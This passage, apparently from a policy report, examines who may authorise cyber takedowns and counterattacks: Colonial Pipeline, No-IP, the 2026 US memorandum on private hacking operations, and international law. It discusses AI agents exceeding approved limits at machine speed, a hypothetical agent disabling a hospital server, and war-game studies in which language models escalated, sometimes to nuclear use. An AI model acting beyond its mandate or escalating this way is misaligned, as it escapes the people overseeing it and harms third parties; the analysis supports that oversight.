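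These limits leave dangerous equipment exposed for longer if an attack is real, so the design of the network matters more than it does in an office. The manufacturer could set up its systems so the factory can run without the office network, and test this during planned maintenance. If the factory has run safely on its own for eight hours in a test, the mandate could let the agent disconnect it from the office network at any time. The duty manager would then have most of a working day to decide what to do next while the machines kept running.

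## Taking services offline

Shutting down the manufacturer's ordering system would be a takedown, which means ending or suspending a service that others rely on, whether it is one's own or somebody else's. The customers would have no say in the decision. The manufacturer could also suffer a takedown if its cloud provider suspended its account or a court seized an internet domain it happened to share with criminals.

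| Who takes what offline | Who pays for a mistake | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| An operator, its own service | The operator and its customers | The operator |
| A provider, a customer's account | The customer and everyone who relies on it | The provider, within its contract and the law |
| An authority or company, criminal infrastructure | Innocent people who share the infrastructure | Usually a court |

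An operator that shuts down its own service by mistake loses revenue, which gives it a reason to be careful. A provider that suspends the wrong customer may lose one account. Police who disable the wrong server may lose nothing, so the case for requiring an outsider's approval is strongest for police.

### Colonial Pipeline and the authority to stop

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US east coast. Just before 5:00 on the morning of Friday 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the company's office network and told the operations supervisor in the control centre. The supervisor ordered staff to shut down the pipeline. They began at about 5:55 and had closed all 5,500 miles by 6:10.

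Joseph Blount, the chief executive, described this sequence to a Senate committee a month later. The supervisor had used stop-work authority, a standing permission to halt work without first asking management if it looks unsafe. Blount made the ransom decision himself and authorised a payment of about $4.4 million.

The supervisor feared that the ransomware would spread to the computers that control the pumps and valves. Investigators later found no evidence that the attackers had reached those computers, so the shutdown may have been unnecessary. But nobody in the control centre could have known that at 5:55, and the supervisor knew how to stop a pipeline safely.

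Restarting the pipeline was harder than stopping it. Colonial began the restart on 12 May, after drivers had emptied petrol stations across the south-east. In 2022 the federal pipeline regulator proposed a fine of nearly $1 million. It alleged, among other things, that Colonial had not planned properly for a manual restart and that this had worsened the shortages. A company that lets its operating staff stop a service also needs a rehearsed plan for restarting it.

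The manufacturer could give its duty manager the same authority over the ordering system. The company's AI agent could be allowed to do less, such as make the system read-only, so that customers can see their orders but not change them. That would limit what an intruder could alter while the manager decides whether to shut the system down completely, though it would not stop the intruder from copying data.

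### When a provider suspends a customer

A hosting or cloud company can suspend a customer by disabling the customer's logins, stopping its rented machines or blocking their traffic. An AI company can reject every request that carries the customer's access key, which stops any of the customer's agents that depend on the company's model, possibly in the middle of a task. The customer cannot override either decision, because the provider controls the equipment.

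How much notice a customer gets depends mostly on the contract. Amazon Web Services' standard agreement has allowed it to suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it decides that the customer's use poses a security risk. Google Cloud's terms have given customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use rules, except when there is an urgent threat to the service or to other customers. Under either contract, the service can stop before anyone at the customer has read the notice.

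In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires a hosting company that suspends an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms to give the customer its reasons and disclose any use of automation in the decision. Larger online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, must also offer a free complaints procedure and may not let software alone decide complaints. A business that only rents servers from a hosting company generally has a right to the reasons but not to the complaints procedure.

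Software already makes many of these decisions, especially about spam, payment fraud and stolen accounts. In 2021, a San Francisco father photographed his small son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photographs, and Google closed his account. The police cleared him, but Google rejected his appeal, *The New York Times* reported in 2022. An appeal offers little protection if the second reviewer defers to the first decision.

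Automation can also end a service when nobody has accused the customer of anything. In May 2024 Google Cloud deleted a private cloud belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. A Google employee had left a field blank while setting up the cloud, so the software gave it a fixed term and deleted it when the term ended. Unlike the expiry of a mandate, which returns decisions to a person, this expiry led to the most destructive outcome available. UniSuper received no warning, because Google's system sent one only if the customer had requested the deletion. The fund needed about a week to restore members' access, helped by backups at another provider.

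AI companies also suspend attackers' accounts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it identified them during a ten-day investigation. A provider in this position has to weigh the harm an account may do against what investigators could learn by watching it, and may also have to warn the targets.

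Such a provider can mistake a defender's agent for an attacker. At 2:40 on Sunday morning, the manufacturer's agent might ask its model to take apart the intruder's program and explain how it steals passwords. If the AI company's misuse filter suspended the account for this, an appeal answered on Monday would come too late. The manufacturer can arrange an emergency contact at the AI company beforehand and keep a second supplier, but its analysts also need to be able to continue by hand.

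### From evidence to a redirected domain

Suppose the program on the manufacturer's laptop fetches its instructions from an internet domain. The laptop looks up the address of the machine behind that domain in the domain name system, the internet's directory. Whoever can change the directory entry can redirect the laptop, and every other infected machine, to a different machine.

Investigators first run the malware on an isolated computer and record which domains it contacts. They compare several samples because malware may also contact innocent sites. They then identify the company that can change each domain's entry. For a .com domain, this is the registry, which keeps the master list.

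Prosecutors and companies that want to take a criminal service offline need legal authority. US prosecutors can ask a judge for a seizure warrant. A company such as Microsoft can sue the unknown operators and request a temporary restraining order. The judge may hear only the applicant and keep the case secret until the order takes effect, because criminals who learned of it would move to new domains. In US federal courts, a restraining order issued this way lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it, and a private applicant must normally provide security to cover the losses of anyone wrongly restrained.

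Once the registry receives the order, it points the domain to a sinkhole, a server that the investigators control. Infected machines then contact the sinkhole and get no instructions. Investigators use the record of the machines' addresses to warn their owners. The operators can contest the order at a later hearing, though criminals rarely attend.

An AI agent could speed up the analysis of samples and draft much of the application. A judge would still decide whether to approve it, but would have only one side's account of the evidence and no one present to point out what the order might break.

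Microsoft's 2014 action against No-IP went wrong in this way. No-IP gives customers a fixed name for a computer whose internet address keeps changing, which is useful for reaching a home camera and for controlling malware. Microsoft identified more than 18,000 names that criminals were using, and a federal court in Nevada gave it control of more than twenty of No-IP's domains without first hearing from No-IP.

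Microsoft meant to block the malicious names and answer normally for the rest, but a technical error cut off legitimate users too. No-IP put the number of affected names at about four million, so fewer than one in 200 had been on Microsoft's list. No-IP also complained that Microsoft had never contacted it, and said it would have blocked the malicious names itself. Microsoft returned the domains within days, and in the settlement accepted that No-IP had not knowingly taken part in the crimes.

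The FBI's April 2021 operation was much narrower. Attackers had exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to install web shells on thousands of servers. These small programs let the attackers control a server remotely. Many owners removed them, but hundreds of servers in the United States still had one. A federal court in Texas authorised the FBI to enter those servers, copy the web shells as evidence and delete them, without asking the owners.

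FBI staff sent the deletion command through the web shells, naming the exact file to remove. They had tested the command and consulted an outside expert. The FBI did not fix the flaws or look for other malware, so a server could remain vulnerable or infected. It tried to notify the owners afterwards, by email or through their internet providers.

Judges approved both operations. The FBI had approval to remove one kind of file from a defined group of machines, and an error would probably have affected one server at a time. Under Microsoft's order, a failure of Microsoft's own equipment could have affected every customer on the seized domains. A judge, like an analyst in a SOC, should therefore ask how many others use the target and whether the applicant has tested what it plans to do.

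### The memorandum of 12 August 2026

The US government now plans to use private companies for operations that go further than redirecting a domain. President Trump signed *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* on 12 August 2026. It orders the National Coordination Center, part of a federal task force on homeland security, to run a programme in which vetted American companies hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. One reason given in the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, is that American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to such crime in 2025.

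Companies may carry out two kinds of operation. In a surveillance operation they enter a system without its owner's permission and try to remain undetected. In an effects operation they manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems or data.

A company must first pass vetting of its skills, past operations, staff and premises, and sign a contract with the Department of Justice or the Department of Homeland Security. It can then receive information about attacks from other businesses or public agencies, and propose an operation in a standard "package". The programme's two executive directors, one from each department, must check the package against the plans of other agencies, including the armed forces and intelligence services, and approve it in writing before the company acts.

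Under this program, a business that has been attacked can pass on what it knows but gains no right to strike back. Aaron Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, expect the participants to be mainly defence and intelligence contractors and small firms that specialise in offensive hacking.

The programme combines approval of each operation with limits set in advance:

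| Provision | Form of oversight | Who has to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Written approval of every package | Human in the loop | The two directors |
| Only foreign criminal groups as targets | Human in command | The directors, under procedures they write |
| No operation resulting in a "Critical Outcome" | Human in command | The directors beforehand, the company during the operation |
| Stop and report after exceeding the approved limits | Human in command | The company |
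| Review of each company at least once a year | Human in command | The directors |
| Bond of at least $1 million, if the contract requires it | Penalty afterwards | The two departments |

Each package approval covers an entire operation, however many machines it involves. A company approved to disable a criminal group's servers may take thousands of separate steps before any official reviews the operation again. The approved package serves as a mandate for those steps, and the company or its software decides what to do within it.

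An action has a Critical Outcome if it is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The directors may not approve such an action, and the memorandum does not specify whether anyone more senior may.

A company that comes to believe an operation under way may have a Critical Outcome must notify the coordination centre immediately, but the clause does not require it to stop the operation. That duty is in a separate clause about operations that exceed their approved limits. The detailed procedures could easily close this gap by requiring the company to pause the operation, if that is safe, as soon as it reports the danger.

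A company must stop if it discovers that it has gone beyond what the directors approved, for example by hitting a computer in the United States. It must then notify the centre and carry out "minimization procedures", which in surveillance law means limiting what it keeps and shares about people it should not have targeted.

In a commentary for the Aspen Institute's Aspen Digital programme, the former White House cyber official Devin Lynch objects that the company performs every step in this sequence. It has to notice its own error, stop itself and report itself, although it could lose money and future contracts by reporting. Lynch therefore argues that signing off on an operation at the start is not the same as supervising it. The criticism is fair, and officials could address part of it by watching operations live and being able to halt them directly. The memorandum's call for the government's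 "complete oversight and control" leaves room for such a requirement but does not impose one.

The departments may require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. Lynch compares this with the bonds that the Continental Congress demanded in 1776 from privateers, the private ships it licensed to attack enemy vessels. He argues that governments command their agents but require bonds from their licensees, and concludes that the companies are really licensed hunters.

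The comparison is less decisive than Lynch suggests, because a government can both command a contractor and penalise it financially. The bond's size and purpose are greater weaknesses. If a company repeated the No-IP outage, the $1 million bond would come to 25 cents for each affected name. In a restraining-order case, the security is there to compensate people the order wrongly harms, but the memorandum has no provision for using the bond to compensate people a company wrongly harms. A larger bond would deter big companies better but might exclude the small ones the programme is also meant to attract.

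The programme excludes any group that is an institutional part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction. But the directors are to assume that a group is neither unless there is clear intelligence to the contrary, so the programme could target a gang that a government merely funds or tolerates. This assumption speeds up approval, but it also leads to more mistakes about who is behind a group, which could provoke a state to retaliate.

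Judges have a smaller role than in the takedowns of 2014 and 2021. A company needs a court's authorisation only if an operation targets an American or if the Constitution, federal law or international law otherwise requires it. Operations against many foreign servers may need only the directors' written approval.

Lynch would rather expand existing methods, such as international police operations with warrants and Microsoft's civil lawsuits, because he considers them far less risky. The No-IP action was one of those lawsuits, so a court's involvement does not prevent large mistakes. But the lawsuit gave No-IP a named opponent and a public case, and No-IP had its domains back within days. If a company secretly disrupts a foreign server, the server's owner may never find out whom to complain to.

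### What automation could change

Under the memorandum, the coordination centre must also use automation to streamline the programme "wherever appropriate". This duty is subject to the memorandum's other requirements, so software cannot replace the directors' written approval, though it could leave them with little to do except sign.

Suppose a director can spend 30 hours a week reviewing packages. With 30 packages, each gets an hour. If software helps companies prepare 600, each gets three minutes, and the director would still sign every package but would depend on a summary that software probably wrote. *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the bureau wants more frequent disruption operations, which adds to this pressure.

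Companies that automate their operations could far exceed the limits before they have to stop. The memorandum does not mention AI agents and does not forbid companies to use them. The duty to stop begins only when a company discovers that it has exceeded its limits. If an agent working from a faulty list disrupts 50 servers a minute, and an employee notices after 20 minutes, the agent will already have disrupted 1,000 servers.

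The law firm Crowell & Moring, which advises potential participants, warns in *License to Hack* (2026) that autonomous tools will outpace human oversight and make companies more likely to exceed their approved limits. Cooper and Chertoff add that an agent that bypasses those limits is by definition acting outside government supervision, so its owner may lose any legal protection that came with the approval.

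Automation could also strengthen the limits. A simple program outside the agent's control could block any address outside the approved package. It could also end the operation when the approval expires or after the operation has affected a set number of machines. The program would not catch a wrong address that the directors had approved, so they would need to spend the time it saves checking the addresses.

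The directors could limit the number of packages to what they can read properly, and plant a few flawed ones to measure how many they catch. They could also require a new approval before an agent changes its method or adds a target. Without such rules, automation seems more likely to weaken the programme's oversight than to improve it, because the memorandum calls for streamlining but sets no minimum standard for a review.

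### Since August

The directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to agree on operating procedures. In September the Justice Department was still working through the rules. Geller (2026) reports in *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics* that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, defended the programme at the end of that month, arguing that it would benefit all Americans.

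Four days after the deadline, DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported that the administration was still moving to appoint the programme's leaders and had not settled how to pay or protect companies. By early December, there was no public sign of finished procedures. Some may remain secret even once finished, because the workflow and targeting rules must follow a classified annex. The directors' first report is due in February 2027.

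In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Leonard Bailey doubts that executives of companies able to operate on a large scale will accept the poorly defined legal and operational risks of joining the programme. If he is right, the programme will depend on smaller firms, which have less money to compensate anyone they harm.

### Acting only on systems one controls

In *Fighting AI with AI*, Roberto Baldoni (2026), a former head of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, proposes a way for companies to act quickly without entering anyone else's network. He notes that a company hosting an AI agent can usually monitor, restrict or stop it, while a government often cannot. Governments would set thresholds for intervention in advance. Once an agent crossed one, the company hosting it could take narrow, reversible measures on systems the company controls, such as revoking the agent's access,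 isolating its resources or suspending it. Public authorities would lead any response beyond those measures, and entering an adversary's or a third country's systems would always require a government's authorisation.

Baldoni presents this as consistent with the memorandum, but the two rely on different forms of oversight. His providers would act under a mandate, without seeking approval for each case. The memorandum's companies need written approval for each operation because they work on other people's machines. The difference makes sense because a provider knows what runs on its own equipment and can usually restore it, while a company that breaks into a foreign server knows much less about what runs there or how to restore it.

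His proposal also avoids some of the problems that Nikita Shah and Emily Harding raise in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. One is legal authority. American offensive cyber operations normally come under the laws governing the armed forces or the intelligence services, and neither department in charge of the programme has the military powers. A provider that suspends an agent on its own servers can generally rely on its contract instead.

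Identifying an attacker also takes time. Shah and Harding point out that criminal gangs and governments overlap, especially in Russia, and that telling them apart could take months of intelligence work, by which time the chance to act may have passed. A provider doesn't need to know who sent an agent to stop it from stealing passwords.

Their concern that agencies may interfere with each other's work applies to both schemes. A provider that suspends an account may end a police operation that was monitoring it. The thresholds would therefore need to include a way for an authority to ask a provider to wait, and a limit on how long victims can be left exposed.

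It is harder to decide how much legal protection participating companies should have. CSIS recommends that Congress initially give them blanket protection and review it after a year. This would probably attract more companies, but it would also weaken their reasons to be careful in the first year, when everyone has the least experience. Protecting only actions within a written approval would reward companies for respecting the limits. Shah and Harding's other suggestions are more cautious. They propose a list of permitted targets and a pilot restricted to something like seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets.

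Providers acting under Baldoni's rules would want protection as well, because a customer may sue over a wrongful suspension. Even a "reversible" suspension can harm the customer. A cloud company can switch a hospital's booking agent back on in seconds, but the hospital may have missed a day's appointments. A provider should therefore have to show that it used the narrowest measure available, told the customer at once and had someone on duty to hear an appeal. If an intruder had stolen one of the manufacturer's access keys, for example, the provider could disable that key, telephone the duty manager and leave the rest of the account running.

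## Acting outside one's own network and the risk of escalation

Disconnecting a laptop or suspending a customer's account changes only systems that the defender or its provider controls. If an AI agent disables a server in another country, that country's government may see this as an attack by a foreign state and respond. A mistake could then lead to escalation, a rise in the intensity of a conflict between adversaries, which security staff cannot reverse from a console.

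The manufacturer has no authority to do this. Such operations belong to armed forces, police and intelligence agencies, and now also to the companies that the US government plans to enlist under its August 2026 memorandum.

### How an automatic response could widen a conflict

Suppose a government's AI agent guards the national electricity grid, with standing authority to disable any foreign server that attacks the grid. Malicious commands reach the grid from a server abroad, and the agent disables that server two seconds later.

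The agent has only the address of the last machine in the chain, which is rarely the attacker's own. To find out who controls that machine, investigators compare the code and methods with earlier attacks, but attackers can plant false evidence. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces of a North Korean group's work. Researchers needed weeks to show that the traces were forged. In 2020, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. An automatic response based on the code alone would probably have hit the wrong country.

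Even a low error rate makes a mistake likely over many attacks. If the agent identifies the responsible state correctly 95% of the time and responds to 50 attacks a year, the chance that it gets all 50 right is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, assuming errors are independent.

In this case the server belongs to a hospital in a country that is not involved in the dispute. The attackers broke into it months ago and use it as a relay. Disabling it interrupts the attack until they switch to another relay, but it also takes down the hospital's appointment system. The government of the hospital's country now has a grievance against the defending country.

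The effect may also spread beyond the server. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, destructive software hidden in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. It spread through company networks to firms such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and the White House later put the damage at more than $10 billion. People launched NotPetya deliberately, and they were not responding to an attack. Even so, a defensive tool that copies itself between machines could spread out of control in the same way.

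The hospital's government then has to work out what the other side intended. It can see that a foreign military disabled a hospital system, but not that software picked the target. The military can explain that nobody ordered it, but a government that had ordered it would say the same, so the explanation may not help much.

The danger grows if both sides automate their responses. Suppose each side answers an attack with one k times as large:

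size of the nth response = kⁿ × size of the first attack

If k is 0.8, the tenth response is about a tenth of the size of the first attack. If k is 1.2, it is about six times as large. Both sides could reach 1.2 even if each is trying only to match the last attack, because each might overestimate the damage it has suffered by 20%. Officials make that mistake too, but ten exchanges between governments would probably take weeks, so somebody could notice the escalation. Ten exchanges between AI agents might take less than a minute.

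Cyber operations have seldom led to wider conflict so far. Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) that cyber operations are generally poor tools for escalation, partly because they take a long time to prepare and have limited effects. Governments sometimes choose them as the milder option. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and the US reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead. This record is reassuring about operations that officials had time to consider, but it is weaker evidence about automatic responses, because the restraint may have come from the officials.

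### What Snowden alleged about MonsterMind

The best-known allegation of an automatic counterattack came from Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Wired's *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously* (2014) reports Snowden's account of a system that would neutralise foreign cyberattacks instantly and could launch retaliatory strikes. According to a passage from the magazine's interview, which the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog carries under *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014), software had detected and blocked attacks at the point of entry for decades, but MonsterMind would also fire back without human involvement.

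Snowden objected that the program could misidentify the source of an attack, because attackers can route attacks through third countries (The Moscow Times, 2014). In his example, someone in China makes an attack look Russian, and the United States retaliates against a Russian hospital.

The US government has never confirmed that MonsterMind could retaliate, and no public document shows that the NSA finished it or used it to attack anyone. Wired itself called the details scant and described the program as under development, while a news agency story in The Christian Science Monitor, *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, described it as planned. The case is therefore evidence that an insider took the danger seriously, but it does not show how an automatic counterattack works in practice.

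### Who may authorise an operation abroad

The US rules on military cyber operations are partly secret, but their outline is public. A 2012 presidential directive, which Snowden leaked, required the President's approval for operations likely to have significant consequences, with an exception for emergencies. In 2018 the Trump administration replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which is still classified. Paul Ney, then the Defense Department's general counsel, said in a 2020 speech that it allows the President to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive operations.

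In 2018 Congress also provided that the President and the Secretary of Defense may authorise US Cyber Command to take proportional action in foreign networks if Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an active, systematic and continuing campaign of cyberattacks against the United States. Another law requires the Secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive operation.

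Officials below the Secretary also hold this authority. *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), allows the military's combatant commanders to use cyber weapons under either their own authorities or those of the head of Cyber Command. No public rule gives the decision to software, although a classified one might.

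A law that Japan's parliament passed in May 2025 allows the police, and the armed forces on the prime minister's order, to enter and disable servers used in serious cyberattacks, including servers abroad. They normally need prior approval from an independent commission, and must also consult the foreign minister if the server is abroad. If there is no time to get approval, they may act and notify the commission afterwards.

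The American rules mostly determine how far down the chain of command a decision may be delegated, while Japan's require prior approval from a commission outside that chain, except in urgent cases. This exception works as long as urgent cases are rare. An agent that can respond in two seconds could make almost every case look too urgent to wait for the commission, and the approval requirement would then protect very little. A government that automates under such a law should therefore define urgency by the harm that delay would cause, not by how fast its software can act.

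### The Pentagon's weapons policy leaves out cyber

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Designers must allow the people in charge of a weapon to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when it uses force. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from an operator. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

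None of this applies to a program that chooses and disables foreign servers, because the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version already exempted cyber weapons. It also noted that the directive does not require a human in the loop, despite a common belief that it does, and that the phrase did not appear in the department's policy.

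The exclusion still appears to be in force, but the directive is under revision. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the latest update to January 2023. On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The government had still not published one in late September, according to 谭 (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for China's Xinhua news agency that cites *The Washington Post*. By early December there was no public sign of a replacement.

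The order to update the directive does not mention the cyber exclusion, so the new version may keep it. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a fast rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Removing the exclusion would at least bring cyber weapons under whatever safeguards remain.

Vendors are unlikely to fill the gap. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon moved this year to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The June memorandum also calls for contracts or other means to prevent companies from disabling or materially changing mission-critical AI systems without the government's knowledge and approval. An army has good reason to insist on this in wartime, but it means the military itself must be able to halt its AI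 agents.

### What the July 2026 testing instruction covers

The testing instruction took effect on 15 July 2026. It covers any code that uses decision logic, including AI-enabled logic, to cause an attack effect, and lists more than twenty things for testers to consider before anyone uses a cyber weapon.

Three of the tests are relevant to escalation. Testers assess collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to systems, people or organisations outside the target, and "co-optability", or how easily someone else could take over or reuse the weapon. They also assess attribution, meaning how far the weapon and its data reveal who made it and why. This helps the military learn whether others could trace an attack to the United States, not whether the United States has identified the right attacker.

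The instruction does not limit how independently a weapon may act and does not require a human to approve a target. An autonomous weapon can perform as designed in thorough testing and still be subject to no rule about when it may choose a target alone.

The coverage also has gaps. It excludes unmodified, publicly available software. A script that directs a commercial AI model to attack a server would seem to count as a cyber weapon, but the model on its own might not, even though it would make most of the choices. The coverage also excludes cyber methods that rely on the target's own built-in functions.

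In an emergency, combatant commanders may waive some, but never all, of the tests for operations under their own authorities. For operations under Cyber Command's authorities, they must ask its commander for a waiver, and the request form lets them seek one with no time limit. Staff must still complete the skipped tests later and report any unintended consequences. Testing afterward is a sensible way to learn from emergencies, but it comes too late to prevent collateral damage, such as harm to a hospital.

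The people who use these weapons must still follow other rules, including the law of war and their rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and how forces may act. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But these rules are general, so a commander would have to work out what they require of a particular agent.

### The law on hitting back

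International law has no separate category for acts by software. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules on state responsibility in articles completed in 2001. Under these rules, the acts of a state's armed forces count as the state's own, even if the forces exceed their instructions. So do the acts of private groups if the state instructs, directs or controls them. A government whose military AI agent disables a hospital server is therefore unlikely to escape responsibility by showing that the agent went beyond its mandate. No international court has yet decided such a case.

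Governments disagree about whether merely entering a foreign server is unlawful. France holds that an unauthorised intrusion can violate a state's sovereignty, while Britain does not accept a separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations. Disabling the server is more likely to be unlawful, so the defending state would need a legal justification.

One possibility is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking international law. It must not involve force, its effects should be reversible as far as possible, and it must end when the other state complies. The injured state should first call on the other to stop, and normally also announce the countermeasure, although it may skip the announcement in urgent cases.

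A countermeasure may be directed only against the state responsible for the original wrong. According to the commission's commentary, a state acts at its own risk if it is mistaken about this. In the grid example, the hospital's country did not attack anyone, so the defending state could not call its action a countermeasure unless that country had broken some other duty, such as by knowingly letting attackers use its territory.

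A state can plead necessity even if the other state has done nothing wrong. The action must be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. A power supply is surely an essential interest, but disabling the server was not the only way to protect it if the grid operator could have blocked the server's address at its own firewall.

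The third justification is self-defence, which applies after an armed attack. The UN Charter otherwise forbids the use of force unless the Security Council authorises it. Many governments judge whether a cyber operation counts as force by comparing its scale and effects with those of conventional force. Taking down a booking page would fall below that threshold, while making a power station explode would probably cross it. The threshold for self-defence is less settled, because the United States holds that any unlawful use of force can justify it, while the International Court of Justice has reserved it for graver attacks. If an agent's action has a larger effect than expected, it could push a country over one of these thresholds without anyone having decided to do so.

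### Why proportionality is hard to put in a mandate

All of these responses, except necessity in its narrower form, have to be proportionate, and attacks during a war have to be as well. The word has a different meaning in each case:

| Situation | What the law compares | What someone has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure | The response and the injury suffered | How much harm the original act did, and to what rights |
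| Self-defence | The force used and what it takes to end the attack | Whether something milder would work |
| Attack in an armed conflict | Expected civilian harm and the concrete, direct military advantage | Who depends on the target, and what disabling it would achieve now |

A mandate can easily limit the size of the agent's response, for example to 20 servers, but whether that response is proportionate depends on the harm the attack caused. Disabling 20 servers might be proportionate after an attack that blacked out a city and excessive after one that the grid's filters stopped. The agent would send the same commands in both cases, and two seconds after the first malicious command, nobody knows which case it is.

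Software can help with parts of the judgement. Armed forces already use it to estimate how much a bomb would damage nearby buildings, and an agent might map the services that depend on a server faster than an officer could. But if the software estimates that 300 patients will miss appointments, somebody still has to decide whether that harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and the law provides no formula for doing so.

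A legal adviser can make this judgement in advance for a particular target. If officers have studied a server for months and know that only the attackers use it, the adviser can approve disabling it under stated conditions, and the agent can wait for those conditions. The approval loses its basis if the facts change before it expires, for instance if a clinic starts renting space on the same server. The agent would need to check for such changes immediately before acting and stop if it found one.

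A mandate can also forbid whole categories of action, such as targeting hospitals, using self-spreading tools or causing irreversible effects. Governments should set these limits because they make a disproportionate response less likely, but the law still requires weighing each response against what the other state did. A reversible action that looks harmless and stays within every limit can still be unlawful if the other state did nothing to justify it.

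### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models handle crises, mostly by asking them to advise or play national leaders. These experiments are more about choices such as threats, sanctions and attacks than about technical cyber defence, but they are the closest evidence available on how likely models are to escalate.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) drew attention to the risk that language models will escalate conflicts. Rivera and colleagues had five models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta run eight imaginary nations for 14 turns. Each simulation began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and some built up arms or, rarely, used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4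 without the usual safety training. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2025) compared seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend milder actions to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. A military that changed its supplier might therefore unintentionally change how readily its agent escalates. However, the models answered separate questions, so the study did not measure how a model behaves as a conflict develops.

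Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer war games for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. No model chose to give way, although the models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

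Two of Payne's results are relevant to automatic cyber response. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but escalated much further when it faced a deadline, and an agent responding to an intrusion nearly always faces one. Payne also included accidents, in which a move turned out more violent than the model had chosen, and these occurred in 86% of the games. A real adversary would have to guess whether such a move was an accident, as the hospital's government would in the grid example.

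The 95% figure is a poor basis for a forecast. Twenty-one games is a small sample, the same three models played all of them, and the scenarios were nuclear confrontations with many nuclear options. No humans played for comparison. The models may also have treated the crisis as a game to win, since nothing real was at stake. Newer models have since replaced these three at the frontier and might do better or worse.

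Elbaum and Panter report a more hopeful result in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). They added two simple, non-technical interventions to the design of an earlier war-game study and substantially reduced escalation throughout the game. They conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature. The result shows that escalation depends partly on how people set a model up. Someone could therefore undo the improvement by changing the set-up, and an adversary who can influence what the agent reads might try to do so.

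A mandate for action abroad should therefore require new tests when the model's instructions change, just as it does for a new model version. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a report on cyber strategy in the age of AI agents, recommends government exercises that vary the warning time, the order of attacks, the cooperation of private companies and the risk of escalation. A commander would learn more from running the actual agent through such exercises than from its score in a nuclear wargame designed by others.

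### The Army's exercise

On 27 April 2026 the US Army brought 14 senior technology executives to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise. Their companies included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike, according to the Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). In the scenario, set during a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific, an adversary used AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting faster than human defenders could respond.

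Afterwards, officials discussed giving agents more freedom in a conflict than in peacetime. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, suggested the Army might accept a different level of risk when it faces many attacks at once, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said his staff probably needed to work out a "risk acceptance continuum" for agents.

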